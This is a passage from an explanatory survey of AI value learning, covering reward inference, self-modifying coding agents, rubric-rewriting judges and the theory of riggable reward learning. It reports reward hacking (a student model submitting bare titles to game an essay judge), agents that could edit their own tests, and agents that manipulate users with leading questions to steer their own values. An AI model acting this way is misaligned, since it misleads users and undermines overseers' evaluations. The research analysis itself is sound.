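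Other measures of simplicity do not make the idea work. Penalising slow programs does not rule out the planner that ignores reward, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the standard degenerate pairs, but a program could get around this by using one degenerate pair in some situations and another in the rest.

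Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account of someone's values has to separate them in detail from that person's biases. In one study, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The account would have to state how strong this effect is for each person and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

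This part of the argument is open to challenge. The true pair may be very complex and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, if something like wanting and planning produces behaviour in the brain. Nobody has shown otherwise. Even then, the true pair and its reversal remain about equally simple, and confusing them is the worst mistake a learner can make.

Someone might also object that the argument would undermine physics, where one could in principle put the whole history of the universe into either the laws or the starting conditions. But a physicist who only wants to predict what will happen can accept an odd division between laws and starting conditions, whereas a value learner needs the right division between planner and reward, because it discards the planner and pursues the reward.

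According to Armstrong and Mindermann, a learner needs normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that it could not get from any amount of observation. One example is that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want. In the table above, the designer made a normative assumption by giving sensible users a probability of 90%.

### A hyperprior over planners

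A designer who doubts the 90% might naturally turn to a hyperprior over planners, and Shah and colleagues propose meta-learning a prior over planners as future work. Whether the idea can succeed depends on what else the designer has fixed.

Leave out habitual users for simplicity. Let b be the share of users who prefer blunt replies and h the share who are contrary. With long enough histories, the assistant can see which kind of reply each user mostly picks. The share who mostly pick blunt replies is

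s = b(1 − h) + (1 − b)h

Suppose that the designer gives equal probability to h = 0 and h = 0.1, and that 26% of a very large number of users mostly pick blunt replies.

| What the designer assumes about values | Probability that a tenth of users are contrary |
|---|---|
| 20% of users prefer blunt replies | About 1 |
| 26% of users prefer blunt replies | About 0 |
| Every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely | 0.56 |

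So the AI can learn about planners through the hyperprior, but the same clicks lead to opposite conclusions depending on what the designer assumed about values. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, describe more generally how data can be informative about a quantity they don't determine if the prior links it to one they do determine. Here the data determine s, and the assumption about b links s to h.

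The assumption about b can also be wrong. Suppose 26% of users prefer blunt replies and none are contrary, but the designer fixed b at 20%. The assistant will wrongly infer that some users are contrary. When someone consistently picks blunt replies, it will assign a probability of only 0.69 that the person prefers them.

In the last row, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.56 and then stops changing. If the designer had also allowed h = 0.9, it would have fit the data exactly as well as h = 0.1, because a population in which nearly everyone is contrary and has the opposite preferences makes the same picks. Averaging over the hyperprior gives one joint prior over everybody's planners and rewards, and the data never change the odds between a population and its mirror image.

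Statisticians call such a model partially identified. *Semi-parametric Bayesian Partially Identified Models based on Support Function* (2012) states the general rule that data can narrow the possibilities to a set but cannot provide any information about which one in the set is correct. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) therefore puts a prior only on what the data can determine, and reports the whole set of compatible values. For the assistant, the set would include 26% of people preferring blunt replies if nobody is contrary, 20% if a tenth are, and 74% if everybody is. Reporting the whole set is honest, but it doesn't settle which reply the assistant should send.

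### Learning the planner from demonstrations

Shah and colleagues made the main attempt to learn a human model from data, by adding assumptions they hoped were weak enough to be realistic. They replaced the usual formula for human choice with a value iteration network, a neural network structured like a standard planning method. Given a map and a reward function, the network predicts the demonstrator's actions. Because every step is differentiable, a program can adjust either the planner or the rewards until the predictions match what the demonstrator did.

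Both of their algorithms assume that a person plans the same way in similar tasks. This is a strong assumption, as Shah and colleagues acknowledge, because people probably have different biases in different areas of life. An anti-rational planner can be just as consistent, so each algorithm also needs something more than this assumption.

Algorithm 1 needs some tasks in which the designer already knows what the demonstrator wants. It trains the planner on those tasks, then holds the planner fixed and searches for the rewards that explain behaviour in the remaining tasks.

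Algorithm 2 does not need known rewards, but it assumes that the demonstrator is close to rational. It first trains the planner to imitate a simulated agent that always plans perfectly. It then uses this planner to initially estimate the rewards, and adjusts the planner and rewards together to fit the real demonstrations.

The tests used randomly generated 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried a reward or a penalty. There were six kinds of simulated demonstrator. One planned perfectly. Two overvalued immediate rewards. The "naive" one gave in to temptations along its way, while the "sophisticated" one foresaw them and took a detour. A myopic demonstrator looked only a few steps ahead. An overconfident one underestimated the chance of slipping onto a bad square, and an underconfident one overestimated it. Each kind also had a noisy version that sometimes picked worse actions, making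 12 in all.

Each algorithm received 8,000 demonstrated policies, and Algorithm 1 also received the rewards behind 7,000 of them. The score is the percentage of the maximum true reward that an ideal planner would collect by pursuing the inferred rewards. The last two columns average Shah and colleagues' results for the demonstrators with and without noise.

| Method | All 12 | Without noise | With noise |
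|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 67.0% | 86.6% | 47.4% |
| Network that assumes noisy rationality | 79.7% | 74.6% | 84.8% |
| Algorithm 1 | 89.5% | 86.6% | 92.5% |
| Algorithm 2 | 86.4% | 87.0% | 85.8% |
| Algorithm 2 without the near-rational start | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Exact planner that assumes perfect planning | 71.9% | 95.8% | 48.1% |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming one. But for the six demonstrators without noise, assuming perfect planning did as well as either algorithm, even though five of them had a systematic bias. Shah and colleagues suspect this is because a demonstrator who eventually reaches the best square reveals where it is, and an agent that knows this can do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying.

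They conclude that the loss from using an approximate network outweighs the benefit of learning the planner. For a perfect demonstrator, an exact planner scored 98.1%, while Algorithm 1 scored about 87% and Algorithm 2 between 86% and 89%. Their full results support this conclusion for all demonstrators without noise. For noisy demonstrators, the exact planner's average fell to 48.1% because it had the wrong human model, and the learned planners did far better.

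The near-rational start made the largest difference. Without it, Algorithm 2 recovered almost none of the reward, scoring 2.6% for every demonstrator. It is odd that the scores were identical, but a variant that adjusted the planner and the rewards in turn also failed, at −3.9%. Yet on new maps, Algorithm 2 predicted 72.4% of a perfect demonstrator's actions without the near-rational start, compared with 63.6% with it. A designer who chose between the two versions by predictive accuracy would therefore have picked the one that failed to learn the demonstrator's values.

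Paul Christiano had warned of this in 2015, in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He argued that even with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, nobody knew how to work out what the person wants. More accurate models of the person's behaviour lead only to better imitation. He called modelling the person's mistakes "the main affair", because a machine needs such a model to do better than the person.

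### Mapping behaviour straight to rewards

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without the planner. The training data pairs behaviour with known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, this method matched or beat Algorithm 1 for every kind of demonstrator and came close to the maximum score.

The system also worked on behaviour that was not an attempt at the task. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed the arm reaching towards the goal. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator made no progress. The system could also learn from demonstrators that consistently aimed at the wrong place,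 as long as the error followed a pattern it could correct for.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a suitable network, the predictions converge on the average reward that a Bayesian would infer from the behaviour. As with the meta-learned networks, the training data set the prior, and later behaviour must come from the same source as the training data. The known rewards serve as labels that specify what each demonstrator wanted, which settles the ambiguity between planner and reward. The main robot experiments used 1,280 tasks with 10,000 labelled states each, all from a simulator in which the rewards were already known. With real people, a designer would have to estimate the labels from ratings, preferences or facial expressions, which Schwarzer and colleagues call an important open problem.

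### When the human model is slightly wrong

Schwarzer and colleagues summarise several results which suggest that an approximately correct human model need not give approximately correct values. Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that a wrong human model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. The common assumption that people are noisily rational still leads to the right actions in the long run if and only if people take the best action more often than any other. Hong and colleagues showed in 2023 that when actions can vary continuously, arbitrarily small errors in the human model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. These results show what can happen, but don't establish that it usually does.

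A wrong model of human behaviour may also go unnoticed, because the reward function can compensate for the error. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers people who notice only part of their surroundings, in a task with traffic cones, parked cars and patches of ice. For comparison, it fits a standard model that assumes full attention but allows an extra reward for crossing ice. Under this model, someone who failed to see the ice can appear to like it.

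A learner can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one if it knows about the bias. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person avoids a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so a learner can't tell which one they prefer. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger reward, so a learner that knows about the optimism can infer the preference.

Most methods for learning about human errors also assume that a person's way of acting stays the same over time. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* drops this assumption because people who are still learning a task may choose badly at first and well later. An AI that assumes this consistency could mistake the improvement for a change in values.

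### How much a designer has to assume

Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers too, yet people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share normative assumptions. If designers could identify a small set of these, they might be able to learn the rest from data. Christiano accepts that simple error models are good enough in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, though probably not for designing a city or running a company.

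The simplest source of help is to ask the user. In the example with sensible, contrary and habitual users, the assistant's probability that its user prefers blunt replies was stuck at 0.70, however many picks it observed. If the user now says that they prefer blunt replies, and the designer assumes that such statements are true 90% of the time for every kind of user, the probability rises to 0.96. This improvement depends on the designer's assumption, which is an assumption about the planner. If contrary users instead misreport their preferences 90% of the time, the statement raises the probability only to 0.81, and repeating the statement can never raise the probability above 0.83.

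Evidence about how a mind works might also help. If Alice's decisions came from a program that calculated her odds from the cards, that would suggest she wanted the money. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this inference works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program represent, which is much harder to determine for a brain.

Shared psychology also has limits as a source of assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. The order of questions also affects how people describe their values. A designer who relies on human judgement therefore has to decide whose judgement to use, and under what conditions.

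Another line of reply appeals to the structure of values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people value many things because of what they lead to, so a learner can infer some values from others. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, although he has never seen the cousin near one, because most people value their health. In another of his examples, Miriam values a flu vaccination only because she wants to avoid flu. Its value to her is

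[V(no flu) − V(flu)] × [P(no flu | vaccinated) − P(no flu | not vaccinated)]

If having flu is worth −100 to her, avoiding it is worth 0, and she believes the vaccine lowers her risk from 10% to 4%, then vaccination is worth 6 to her.

This could greatly reduce the number of values a learner has to observe, and it extends to catastrophes nobody has experienced yet. But it still needs a normative assumption. Reversing the sign of every value in the formula makes the vaccination worth −6, and an anti-rational Miriam would still get it. De Font-Reaulx assumes throughout that people act sensibly on their beliefs. He also leaves open what a machine should do when a value rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to smoke only because they think it's harmless.

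Language models offer a further source of shared assumptions, since they learn from vast amounts of text in which people interpret one another. Dragan (2024), in *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a carefully built house of cards. By 2024, she could ask Google's Gemini model, which answered that the owner probably cared about it. She was now concerned that developers usually train systems on a separate reward model learned from human feedback, rather than on the language model's own judgments of what people want. She thought using the language model's answers instead was promising, but models at the time could reverse their answer to a moral question when the wording changed.

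## Machine-discovered update rules and self-modifying agents

The networks trained on coin tosses arrived at Bayes' theorem, an update rule people already knew. Newer systems search for update rules that nobody has written down, and some rewrite part of their own search program. A machine that can find a better way to learn games or programming might also find a better way to learn what people value. The designer would then not have to choose the update rule.

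### An update rule found by search

Suppose the assistant with blunt and gentle replies keeps an estimate of how likely its user is to pick a blunt one. The estimate starts at 0.5, and after each pick the assistant applies the rule

new estimate = old estimate + α × (pick − old estimate)

where a blunt pick counts as 1 and a gentle pick as 0. A designer would normally choose α, the size of the step, but an outer process can learn it. If half the users pick blunt replies 80% of the time and the other half 20%, a user's first two picks match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The expected squared error of the prediction for the second pick is then

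0.25 − 0.18α + 0.25α²

The slope of this formula at α = 0 is −0.18, so a small increase in α reduces the error. A process that keeps following the slope downhill stops at α = 0.36. If users instead pick blunt replies 60% or 40% of the time, one pick reveals less about them, and the process stops at α = 0.04.

Google DeepMind's DiscoRL does this for a whole update rule instead of one number. It works in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. *disco rl* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025), the project page for a paper in *Nature*, describes agents that each have a policy and also make predictions that nobody has assigned a meaning. A separate neural network, the meta-network, uses an agent's predictions and past rewards to set targets for its policy and predictions, which defines the loss the agent minimises. The meta-network starts with random weights,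 so the update rule is random at first.

To improve the meta-network, the researchers run a large population of agents that all learn with it, each in its own environment. They measure how well the agents perform and calculate a meta-gradient, which, like the slope in the example, gives the change to the meta-network that would improve the agents' performance. After many such changes, the rule can train new agents in environments it was not trained on.

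Oh and colleagues discovered the first version, Disco57, using 57 Atari games, then used it unchanged to train agents on two other collections, ProcGen and DMLab-30. They added those collections to the training for a second version, Disco103, and tested both versions on three more games, Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. They report that DiscoRL beat the best existing methods on some benchmarks and was competitive on others. It also worked for agents with many more parameters than those used in the search, and it improved as the number and variety of environments increased. The agents' predictions tracked upcoming events, such as large rewards.

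This is a considerable advance on the work of Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020). In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, they had a machine discover both what an agent should predict and how to learn from the predictions. The machine learned this rule only from toy environments, yet the rule achieved what they called non-trivial performance on Atari games.

People still chose the environments, the measure of performance and the gradient method that searched for the rule. They had little evidence to guide their choice of method, as researchers had hardly compared the available ones, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) observe in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*. The fixed measure matters more for value learning, because every environment came with its own reward and the search favoured rules that collect more of it. DiscoRL therefore shows that a machine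 can learn how to pursue a given reward, which is a different skill from working out what the reward should be.

### Agents that edit their own code

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice. Even a change that seems sure to help, such as giving a coding agent a new testing tool, can confuse the agent in a setting the tool wasn't designed for.

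*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent, a Python program that calls a language model and has two tools, for running commands and editing files. The agent reads the logs of its failures, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins an archive of all such agents, and the cycle repeats.

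The archive allows the search to return to an agent that looked unpromising. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent rises with its test score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. If each agent's selection weight were simply its score divided by one plus its number of children, an agent that scored 50% and had nine children would have a weight of 0.05. One that scored 30% and had no children would have a weight of 0.30, making it six times as likely to be chosen. In one run, the line that led to the best agent passed through two versions that did worse than their parents.

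After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.0% to 38.0% on 50 tasks from Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Part of the Polyglot gain comes from selection, because the search had used those 50 tasks to pick the winner. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the same agent's score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The search also used the SWE-bench tasks, so that result may be somewhat inflated too.

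The changes were ordinary engineering, such as finer control over editing and making several attempts before choosing the best. They also helped when the agent ran on other language models. When Zhang and colleagues ran both agents with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the original solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Gains soon tapered off in a version where the original agent made all the changes, so improving the agent that makes the changes helped.

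The language models stayed frozen, and the agents could not change the benchmarks, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. The design also assumes that an agent that gets better at the tasks gets better at modifying itself. This is plausible when the tasks are programming, because self-modification is also programming, but learning to write better poems would not make an agent better at editing its own code.

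### An editable editing procedure

The Darwin Gödel Machine was also limited because people had written the step that turned test results into instructions for the next modification, and no agent could alter it. A designer could add a second system to improve that step, but that system would then be fixed. In *Hyperagents*, which has the same lead author as the earlier paper, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) chose a different design because of this regress. They put the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the modifications into one program, which can edit all of its own code.

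The table gives median scores over five runs on new test tasks. In paper review, the agent predicts whether a conference accepted a research paper, and the score is the share of correct predictions. In reward design, the agent writes a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot, and the score measures how well the trained robot performs the requested task.

| System | Paper review | Reward design |
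|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, with instructions rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| Hyperagents, with the modifying agent frozen | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| Hyperagents, without an archive | 0.00 | 0.12 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.37 |

The zero scores in paper review exaggerate the improvement. The starting agent failed because it did not give its answers in the required format, so some of the early progress was learning the format. The lead over the hand-adapted version was also not statistically significant. The comparison with the frozen modifying agent is more informative because it suggests that the system had become better at improving itself.

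A transfer test supports this. Zhang and colleagues took modifying agents that had developed on paper review and robotics, froze them, and had them build agents for grading mathematics solutions. The frozen agents produced much better graders, whereas the original modifying agent made a median improvement of zero in 50 attempts. The improvements that transferred included general methods such as keeping a memory of past attempts and tracking performance.

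Other researchers have changed different parts of the design. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure that applies to a clade (an agent and its descendants). *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) names Gödel Agent as a second system with an editable modification procedure.

Even in the hyperagent experiments, the tasks, the tests and the language models were fixed, and so was the rule for choosing parents, except in some preliminary trials. In the reward-design task, the agents spent the search writing reward functions that made a robot walk forward. In the final test, they had to make it raise its body as high as possible. They nearly always found rewards that taught it to jump, while the hand-adapted system's rewards often taught it only to stand tall. The agents had become better at turning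 a stated goal into a reward function, but the values still came from outside them, because people stated both goals and a fixed measurement of the robot determined which reward functions were good.

Keeping the test out of an agent's reach is safer because an agent that could edit its own test could raise its score by making the test easier. Even a fixed test may omit something that matters. The 2025 paper warns that the loop could then amplify misalignment from one generation to the next, and suggests adding an unmodifiable part that evaluates the rest and can halt it. This would deliberately restore a level that the system cannot revise.

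### Rewriting the instructions of the judge

Many developers now train language models on scores from another language model, which judges answers against a written rubric. The rubric states what counts as a good answer, so it is closer to a description of values than anything in the systems above. *Toward Evaluative Thinking* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) presents Meta Policy Optimization, a method in which a machine rewrites the rubric during training.

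The method uses three language models. A small one, the student, writes the answers. A larger reward model scores them by the rubric, and reinforcement learning adjusts the student to get higher scores. The third is the meta reward model. After a fixed number of training batches, it receives a sample of questions and answers, the scores, the current rubric and, where they exist, reference solutions. It then works in three steps:

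1. It checks whether the scores were accurate and looks for loopholes that the student is exploiting.
2. It adds criteria, describes existing ones in more detail and adjusts the range of marks. It does this separately for each sampled answer.
3. It merges the resulting revisions into one new rubric.

The theory behind the method treats a rubric as a way of sorting answers into groups. Every answer in a group receives the group's average true reward. If 90 full essays worth 5 points each and 10 bare titles worth nothing fall into the same group, each gets 4.5, so the student can earn 4.5 for a title. A better rubric removes this loophole by separating the essays from the titles. The theory assumes that each group's score is its average true reward, but in practice a language model supplies the score, and it may be wrong about both groups.

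Something close to this example happened in the essay experiment. When the larger of two reward models graded with a fixed rubric from domain experts, the student learned to submit only a title, often scoring 4 or 5 points out of 5. The researchers repeated the run twice with the same result, but they used the same random seed, so the repeats add little. Students trained with Meta Policy Optimization also tried bare titles, very short answers and answers in Chinese, and the meta reward model revised the rubric to stop them.

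GPT-4o then compared essays in pairs. The table gives the resulting Elo ratings, a type of rating also used in chess. Ratings are comparable only within a column. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Source of the rubric | Reward model of 32 billion | Reward model of 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| None (student without this training) | 794 | 889 |
| Basic rubric, fixed | 984 | 1,111 |
| Experts' rubric, fixed | 1,084 | 706 |
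| Rubric refined by an automatic tool, then fixed | 970 | 1,050 |
| Meta Policy Optimization | 1,168 | 1,244 |

With the smaller reward model, the lead over the experts' rubric is 84 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 62% of comparisons. The method also beat a rubric that people had refined by hand over more than 60 training runs. However, a language model judged these essays, and the choice of judge can affect the result. On summaries of American legislation, Meta Policy Optimization came closest to summaries written by people, but GPT-4o preferred those from the automatically refined rubric, which it had helped to write. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o favoured its own criteria, but they have not tested this.

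In mathematics, the method solved 50.4% of problems, compared with 49.3% for the best fixed rubric. With about 5,000 problems, a gap that small could easily be due to chance.

The ethics experiment is the most relevant to values. The student read accounts of real moral conflicts and judged who was in the wrong. The reward model scored only the quality of the student's reasoning and did not see the verdicts of the online community that had discussed the cases. Students trained with an evolving rubric agreed with the community 68.6% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the basic rubric and 58.7% for the automatically refined one. This is encouraging, because nobody trained the student on the community's answers. But one of the two possible verdicts was more common, so a student could gain accuracy just by giving it more often. The untrained student scored 33.8%, well below chance, which may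 mean that it leaned towards the rarer verdict or often gave no usable one.

Meta Policy Optimization can add criteria that were not on the original list, which a Bayesian with fixed support cannot do. The evidence for it is narrower than that suggests, because in the essay and ethics experiments no human judgement entered the loop after training began. Which rubrics counted as better depended on the meta reward model's earlier training and on general instructions that Kim and colleagues wrote once and used for every task. If that model gives kindness too little weight, for example, nothing in the loop would correct it.

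Even so, more recent work gives a good reason to revise rewards during training. *EvoRS* (2026) points out that a reward model can be accurate on a fixed set of answers but become uninformative as the student changes and starts to produce kinds of answers that the set did not contain. It is difficult to keep the revisions tied to something reliable. In *Evidence-Augmented Policy Optimization with Reward Co-Evolution for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026), the reward model learns alongside the student, but only from scores that are consistent with the final outcome. A question about a long document has a correct answer against which to check the scores, but a question about what someone should value may not. *RubricEM* (2026) offers a theorem about a system that improves its answers and its stored rubrics together. The theorem assumes that the two kinds of improvement are aligned, and it does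 not guarantee that the system as built will improve.

### Steering what one will come to value

An agent whose reward depends on an editable rule may be able to influence the edits. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function while acting to maximise it. They define a learning process, ρ, as anything that turns a complete history h (all the agent's actions and observations) into probabilities for reward functions, P(R | h, ρ). The agent chooses the policy that will score highest under whichever reward function it ends up with.

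In their main example, a child decides whether to become a banker or a doctor by asking one parent, whose answer determines the child's reward function. Banking is easier to do well in, so the banker's reward function yields 10 and the doctor's yields 1. If the child knows that the mother would answer "banker" and the father "doctor", it asks the mother because her answer leads to the higher reward. The child already knew what she would say, so it learns nothing from her answer and has in effect chosen its own values.

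A learning process is unriggable if the agent's policy makes no difference to the average reward function it expects to end up with. In symbols, for prior beliefs ξ about the environment, the sum

Σ P(h | π, ξ) P(R | h, ρ) R

over all histories h and reward functions R is the same for every policy π, and the same must hold from any later point in the history. Otherwise the process is riggable. The child's process is riggable because the sum is the banker's reward function under one policy and the doctor's under the other.

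A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. If asking the mother lowers the child's reward by one point under both reward functions, the child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get by asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that unriggable processes never produce this kind of sacrifice, and that every riggable process would produce it after some relabelling of its reward functions.

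Unriggability does not rule out all manipulation. For example, a coin toss might decide whether an agent plays white or black in a chess game. The agent is rewarded for a white win if it plays white, and for a black win if it plays black. Before the toss, it can swap the two rewards so that it will be rewarded when its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

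The stronger condition, which does rule this out, is that the process be uninfluenceable. The reward function must then depend only on facts about the environment that the agent's actions do not affect. Write μ for a possible environment and η for a fixed rule that states which reward function is correct in each one. A process is uninfluenceable if

P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | h, ξ)

where the sum runs over all the possible environments. If the child knows that its parents always agree, its process meets this condition, and asking either of them only reveals which answer was right all along.

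The researchers tested these ideas with simulated agents on a grid of 12 squares. An agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each move reduced its reward by 0.1. An agent that asked nobody gave both reward functions equal weight. For comparison, a second agent had an uninfluenceable process, in which the correct reward function was the one the mother would name if asked, even if nobody asked her.

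| What the agent believes about the parents | First agent, by its own reckoning | First agent, by the mother's answer | Second agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother would say banker, father doctor | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say doctor | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They always agree, on either answer with equal probability | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

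In the first row, the first agent makes four extra moves to ask the mother for an answer it already has. In the second row, the agent avoids both parents and takes the money. It could work out that it should become a doctor, but as long as it doesn't ask, it can count half of the banker's 10 points. In the third row, it asks the father because he is nearer. That process is unriggable, since either parent gives each answer half the time, but it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the agent's choice of whom to ask determines its reward function.

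### Why the safe class updates a fixed prior

The formula for an uninfluenceable process is the same kind of average that collapses a hierarchy of priors into a single prior. The agent begins with ξ, a prior over environments, and a rule η that links each environment to a reward function. Together they give a value prior. Evidence changes the probabilities of the environments by Bayes' theorem, which changes the probabilities of the reward functions but leaves η fixed.

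The example of the assistant that gives blunt or gentle replies shows why such an agent has no reason to rig its evidence. Suppose half its users prefer blunt replies and half prefer gentle ones. The assistant finds blunt replies easier to write well, so it earns 10 for serving a user who prefers blunt replies, 1 for serving a user who prefers gentle ones, and 0 for using the wrong style. It can ask users a neutral question, which they answer truthfully, or a leading one. The leading question gets the answer "blunt" from everyone who prefers blunt replies and from 80% of those who prefer gentle ones, or 90% of all users.

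If the answer defines the assistant's reward, the leading question has an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 and the neutral one has 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5, so the assistant asks the leading question.

The calculation changes if the answer is evidence about a preference the user already has. After a leading question, the answer "blunt" raises the probability that the user prefers blunt replies only from 0.5 to 0.5 / 0.9, or about 0.56. The answer "gentle" lowers it to zero. The average over both answers is 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.5, the same as before the question, and no choice of question could change it.

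| Question | Expected reward if the answer defines the goal | Expected reward if the answer is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Leading | 9.1 | 5.1 |

The second assistant asks the neutral question because the leading one would give it less information, which would lead to more unsuitable replies. The first assistant expects to score 9.1 by asking the leading question, but it scores only 5.1 by its users' actual preferences.

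This protection depends on the agent's own model, so the second assistant must know how leading questions affect people. If it believes that users answer truthfully however it words the question, it has no reason to prefer a leading question, but it may ask one by accident and then trust the answers too much. Making the process uninfluenceable removes a motive for manipulation, but it doesn't give the agent a correct model of people.

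Unriggable processes are also closer to a fixed prior than they look. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, given a rich enough set of environments, any unriggable process has the same expected reward functions as some uninfluenceable process. But the equivalent process can be strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, it assigns 1.5 times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's to the world in which both say "banker", and an equal mixture of the two rewards to worlds in which the parents disagree. These assignments average to the right answer after either parent has spoken, but they are not a plausible account of which career is best.

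### What the protection costs

An uninfluenceable process needs a correct η before the agent starts, and no evidence can revise η afterwards. In the grid experiment, η defined the right career as the one the mother would name. If the father is the better judge, the second agent will never discover that, because his opinion has no bearing on what it is trying to learn.

Human correction has the same problem. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable, because the agent can then affect what those people do. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore decide a great deal in advance. They may even have to define words such as "asking" and "parent" precisely enough for a machine, which is itself a hard problem.

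A general method for making a riggable process uninfluenceable is to define the agent's goal by what the process would have produced if the agent had never been switched on. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward function is in an envelope in an hour can write its own and put it there. If it is instead told to maximise the reward function that would have been there if nobody had switched it on, it gains nothing by tampering, because its own note is no evidence of what that function would have been.

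An assistant that pursues what the user would have wanted without its influence ignores some changes of mind that most people would want to count. A user might ask for blunt replies, receive a gentle one on the day of a medical diagnosis and realise that they prefer gentle replies about their health. The assistant has to ignore this new preference because its own reply caused it. An assistant that accepts every such change, however, has a reason to cause changes that suit it. For an assistant to accept only some of them, its designer would have to specify beforehand which kinds of influence are legitimate, which is also a value judgement.

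Meta Policy Optimization is on the flexible side of this divide. The meta reward model's input includes the student's essays, so the student's behaviour affects its own future rubric. The student could gain from influencing the rubric, because Kim and colleagues train on raw scores, and the maximum score rises as criteria are added. But it has little direct incentive to do so, since each training episode is a single essay of at most 400 tokens and ends before the rubric changes. A system that acted over longer periods and was rewarded for its total score would have the incentive that Armstrong and colleagues describe. They suggest looking for compromise processes that are "almost unriggable" but easier to specify and to modify while they run.

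## Priors supplied or replaced by people

In most of the systems described so far, people choose the starting assumptions and a machine makes every later revision. Two other approaches keep people involved. In one, a machine writes its assumptions in a form people can read, and people judge how plausible the assumptions are. In the other, people compare a model's predictions with what happened and change the model if it predicted badly.

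### Assumptions that people can read

In *Learning the prior*, Christiano (2020) considers an ordinary neural network that trains on one set of cases, D, and then has to make predictions about a different set, D*. For example, D might be forecasts from the last few years and D* questions about the years ahead. The network's predictions depend on an implicit prior that nobody chose, which comes from details of training such as whether it favours small weights. Christiano thinks such priors are far from what a person would ideally believe after studying D, and he regards the difference as a safety problem.

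*Imitative Generalisation* (Barnes, 2021) illustrates this with pictures of dogs. Every husky in the labelled pictures is standing on snow, but some in the unlabelled pictures are on grass. A network could learn that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that "husky" means white pixels in the lower half of the picture. Both theories fit the labelled pictures equally well, and the network may well favour the one about pixels, even though a person would not.

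If D were small, people could read all of it and make the predictions themselves. Christiano's procedure is for a D with perhaps billions of cases:

1. A search proposes a text, Z, containing background assumptions.
2. People judge how plausible Z is.
3. People take Z as true and say how probable it makes the known answer in each case from D.
4. The search looks for the Z with the highest value of log Prior(Z) + Σ log P(y | x, Z), where x is a question from D and y is its answer.
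5. People use the winning Z to predict a random sample of cases from D*, and a network that imitates them predicts the rest.

Since people can't answer every query in steps 2 and 3, networks are trained to imitate them there too. Each network is trained on the same kind of case it will later handle, so its own implicit prior should matter much less.

Suppose the assistant with blunt and gentle replies has records of 20 user choices. Ten followed distressing messages, which all happened to arrive in the evening, and users picked the gentle reply nine times. The other ten followed ordinary daytime messages, and users picked the blunt reply nine times. The assistant now receives a distressing message at noon.

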